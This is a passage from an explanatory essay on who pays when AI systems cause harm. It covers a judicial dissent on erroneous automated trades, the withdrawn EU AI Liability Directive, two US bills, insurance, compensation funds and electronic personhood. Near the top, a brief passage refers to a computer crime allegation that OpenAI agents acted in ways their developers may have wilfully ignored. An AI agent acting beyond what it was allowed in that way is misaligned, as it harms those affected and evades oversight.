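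Lord Mance, who dissented, offered a better starting point for such programs. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and concluded that anyone would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. A judge can apply this test whether a person or a training run produced the price. The majority worried that traders who rely on automatic deals need to know that a court won't undo them later. That is a serious objection, but courts could limit the test to prices as extreme as these.

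A court can judge a mistaken contract by how the bargain looks afterwards, because it only has to decide whether to undo the contract. "Knowingly" in a computer crime law refers to what the defendant knew at the time, so Lord Mance's approach wouldn't help LASST. Its allegation of wilful blindness might help, if it can show that people at OpenAI suspected what the agents were doing and chose not to find out.

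### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission had planned a second law for losses like the refused loan. It proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did. The directive would have applied to claims under each country's ordinary fault rules, so it could have covered economic loss and discrimination in countries where those rules cover them.

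The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have made causation easier to prove. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant breached a relevant duty, that the breach probably influenced what the AI system did, and that the system's output caused the damage. In defined circumstances, the court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

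The proposal could have helped the translator against the lender that left its model learning for a year. The translator could prove that the lender ignored the manual but could hardly prove that this led to one particular refusal. The proposal would not have helped against a developer and a lender who had both been careful, because the translator would still have needed to show fault. It also would not have created a right to a loan. In Germany, for example, the general rule on negligence doesn't usually cover pure economic loss, so the translator would have needed another legal basis, such as a law against discrimination.

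Supporters of the withdrawal said that companies already had to adapt to the AI Act and the new product rules, and that a third set of rules would add cost and confusion. The Commission also doubted that the proposal would produce uniform rules, since each country would have fitted it into its own law. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. He argued that it would leave companies facing different national rules and would mainly benefit the largest technology firms.

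Both sides have a point about uniformity. The proposal would have left 27 systems of fault law in place, but without it those systems also differ in how much they help a claimant who can't see inside a model. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor who studied the question for the European Parliament in 2025, thought the proposal too weak to rescue and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI instead. Strict liability would have helped claimants in cases where everyone was careful, which the withdrawn proposal could not cover.

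### Two bills in the US Congress

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges have decided case by case whether it applies to software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

Two bills introduced in 2025 would change the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make AI systems products under federal law. Victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A business that uses a system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill covers more than the EU directive does because its definition of harm includes financial injury. But the translator would still have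 to show that the lending model was defective or its developer careless.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors, lawyers or financial advisers use the developers' systems. In return, developers would have to publish how a model was designed, what it can do and where it is known to fail, and keep that information up to date. Professionals would remain responsible for using the systems sensibly.

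The case for the RISE Act is that a doctor who knows a tool's limits can often prevent harm more easily than its developer can. This is reasonable when the limits are known, but the developer of a self-trained system may not know them, and the doctor is even less likely to discover them. Protecting the developer would then leave the doctor to pay for a weakness that nobody had described, or leave the patient with no one to claim from. The AI LEAD Act puts that cost on the developer, which is better placed to search for such weaknesses, but it could discourage small developers who can't afford to defend a lawsuit.

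Congress has passed neither bill. Both lapse when its present term ends on 3 January 2027, although their sponsors can introduce them again.

### Insurance, funds and electronic persons

A right to compensation is worth little if the company that owes it has no money. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems should be strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and carry insurance. Britain took a similar approach to self-driving cars in its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the sensor, the map or the trained model was at fault.

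Insurers can also demand tests before they offer cover, as they do with boilers and ships. But self-trained systems are hard to insure, because there are few past claims and a system that keeps learning may soon behave differently from the one the insurer assessed. Shared models can also cause many claims at once. If 10,000 lenders each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, their insurer should expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130. If they all rent the same model and it fails for all of them together, the insurer may receive no claims for decades and then 10,000 in one year. Some insurers are already cautious, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI.

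A compensation fund could cover victims who cannot recover damages under liability law, including those whose claims fail because nobody could have discovered the defect. The new directive allows member states to set up such funds, preferably without public money. The United States has paid for vaccine injuries this way since the late 1980s, using a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against. A levy on robotic mowers could finance a similar fund. The translator would then have to prove the injury but not anyone's fault.

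The weakness of a flat levy is that careful and careless manufacturers pay the same. A fund could reduce this problem by charging more for products with a worse record, or by paying the victim and then suing the careless manufacturer. A fund is much easier to run for physical injuries than for refused loans, since a fund that compensated everyone who might have deserved a loan would have to judge each application again.

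The most radical proposal is to make the AI system itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots could eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Supporters point out that a company has no mind or body either, and that the law treats it as a person because doing so is convenient. An AI system with its own assets would give victims a single defendant when a dozen firms had contributed to it.

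More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in an open letter in 2018, and in 2020 the European Parliament, which had raised the idea, concluded that AI systems didn't need it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant described the main danger in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). An owner could put little or no money into the artificial person and then direct every claim to it. Companies can misuse subsidiaries in this way too, but courts can sometimes hold whoever controls a subsidiary liable, and its directors can be punished. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

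A law could require the owner to give the system enough money to pay for the harm it might cause. The translator would then be about as well off as with compulsory insurance, but judges would have to define a new kind of person. Personhood might help if an agent kept operating after its owner disappeared, since a court could then seize the agent's earnings. Even then, a fund would be more likely to have the money.
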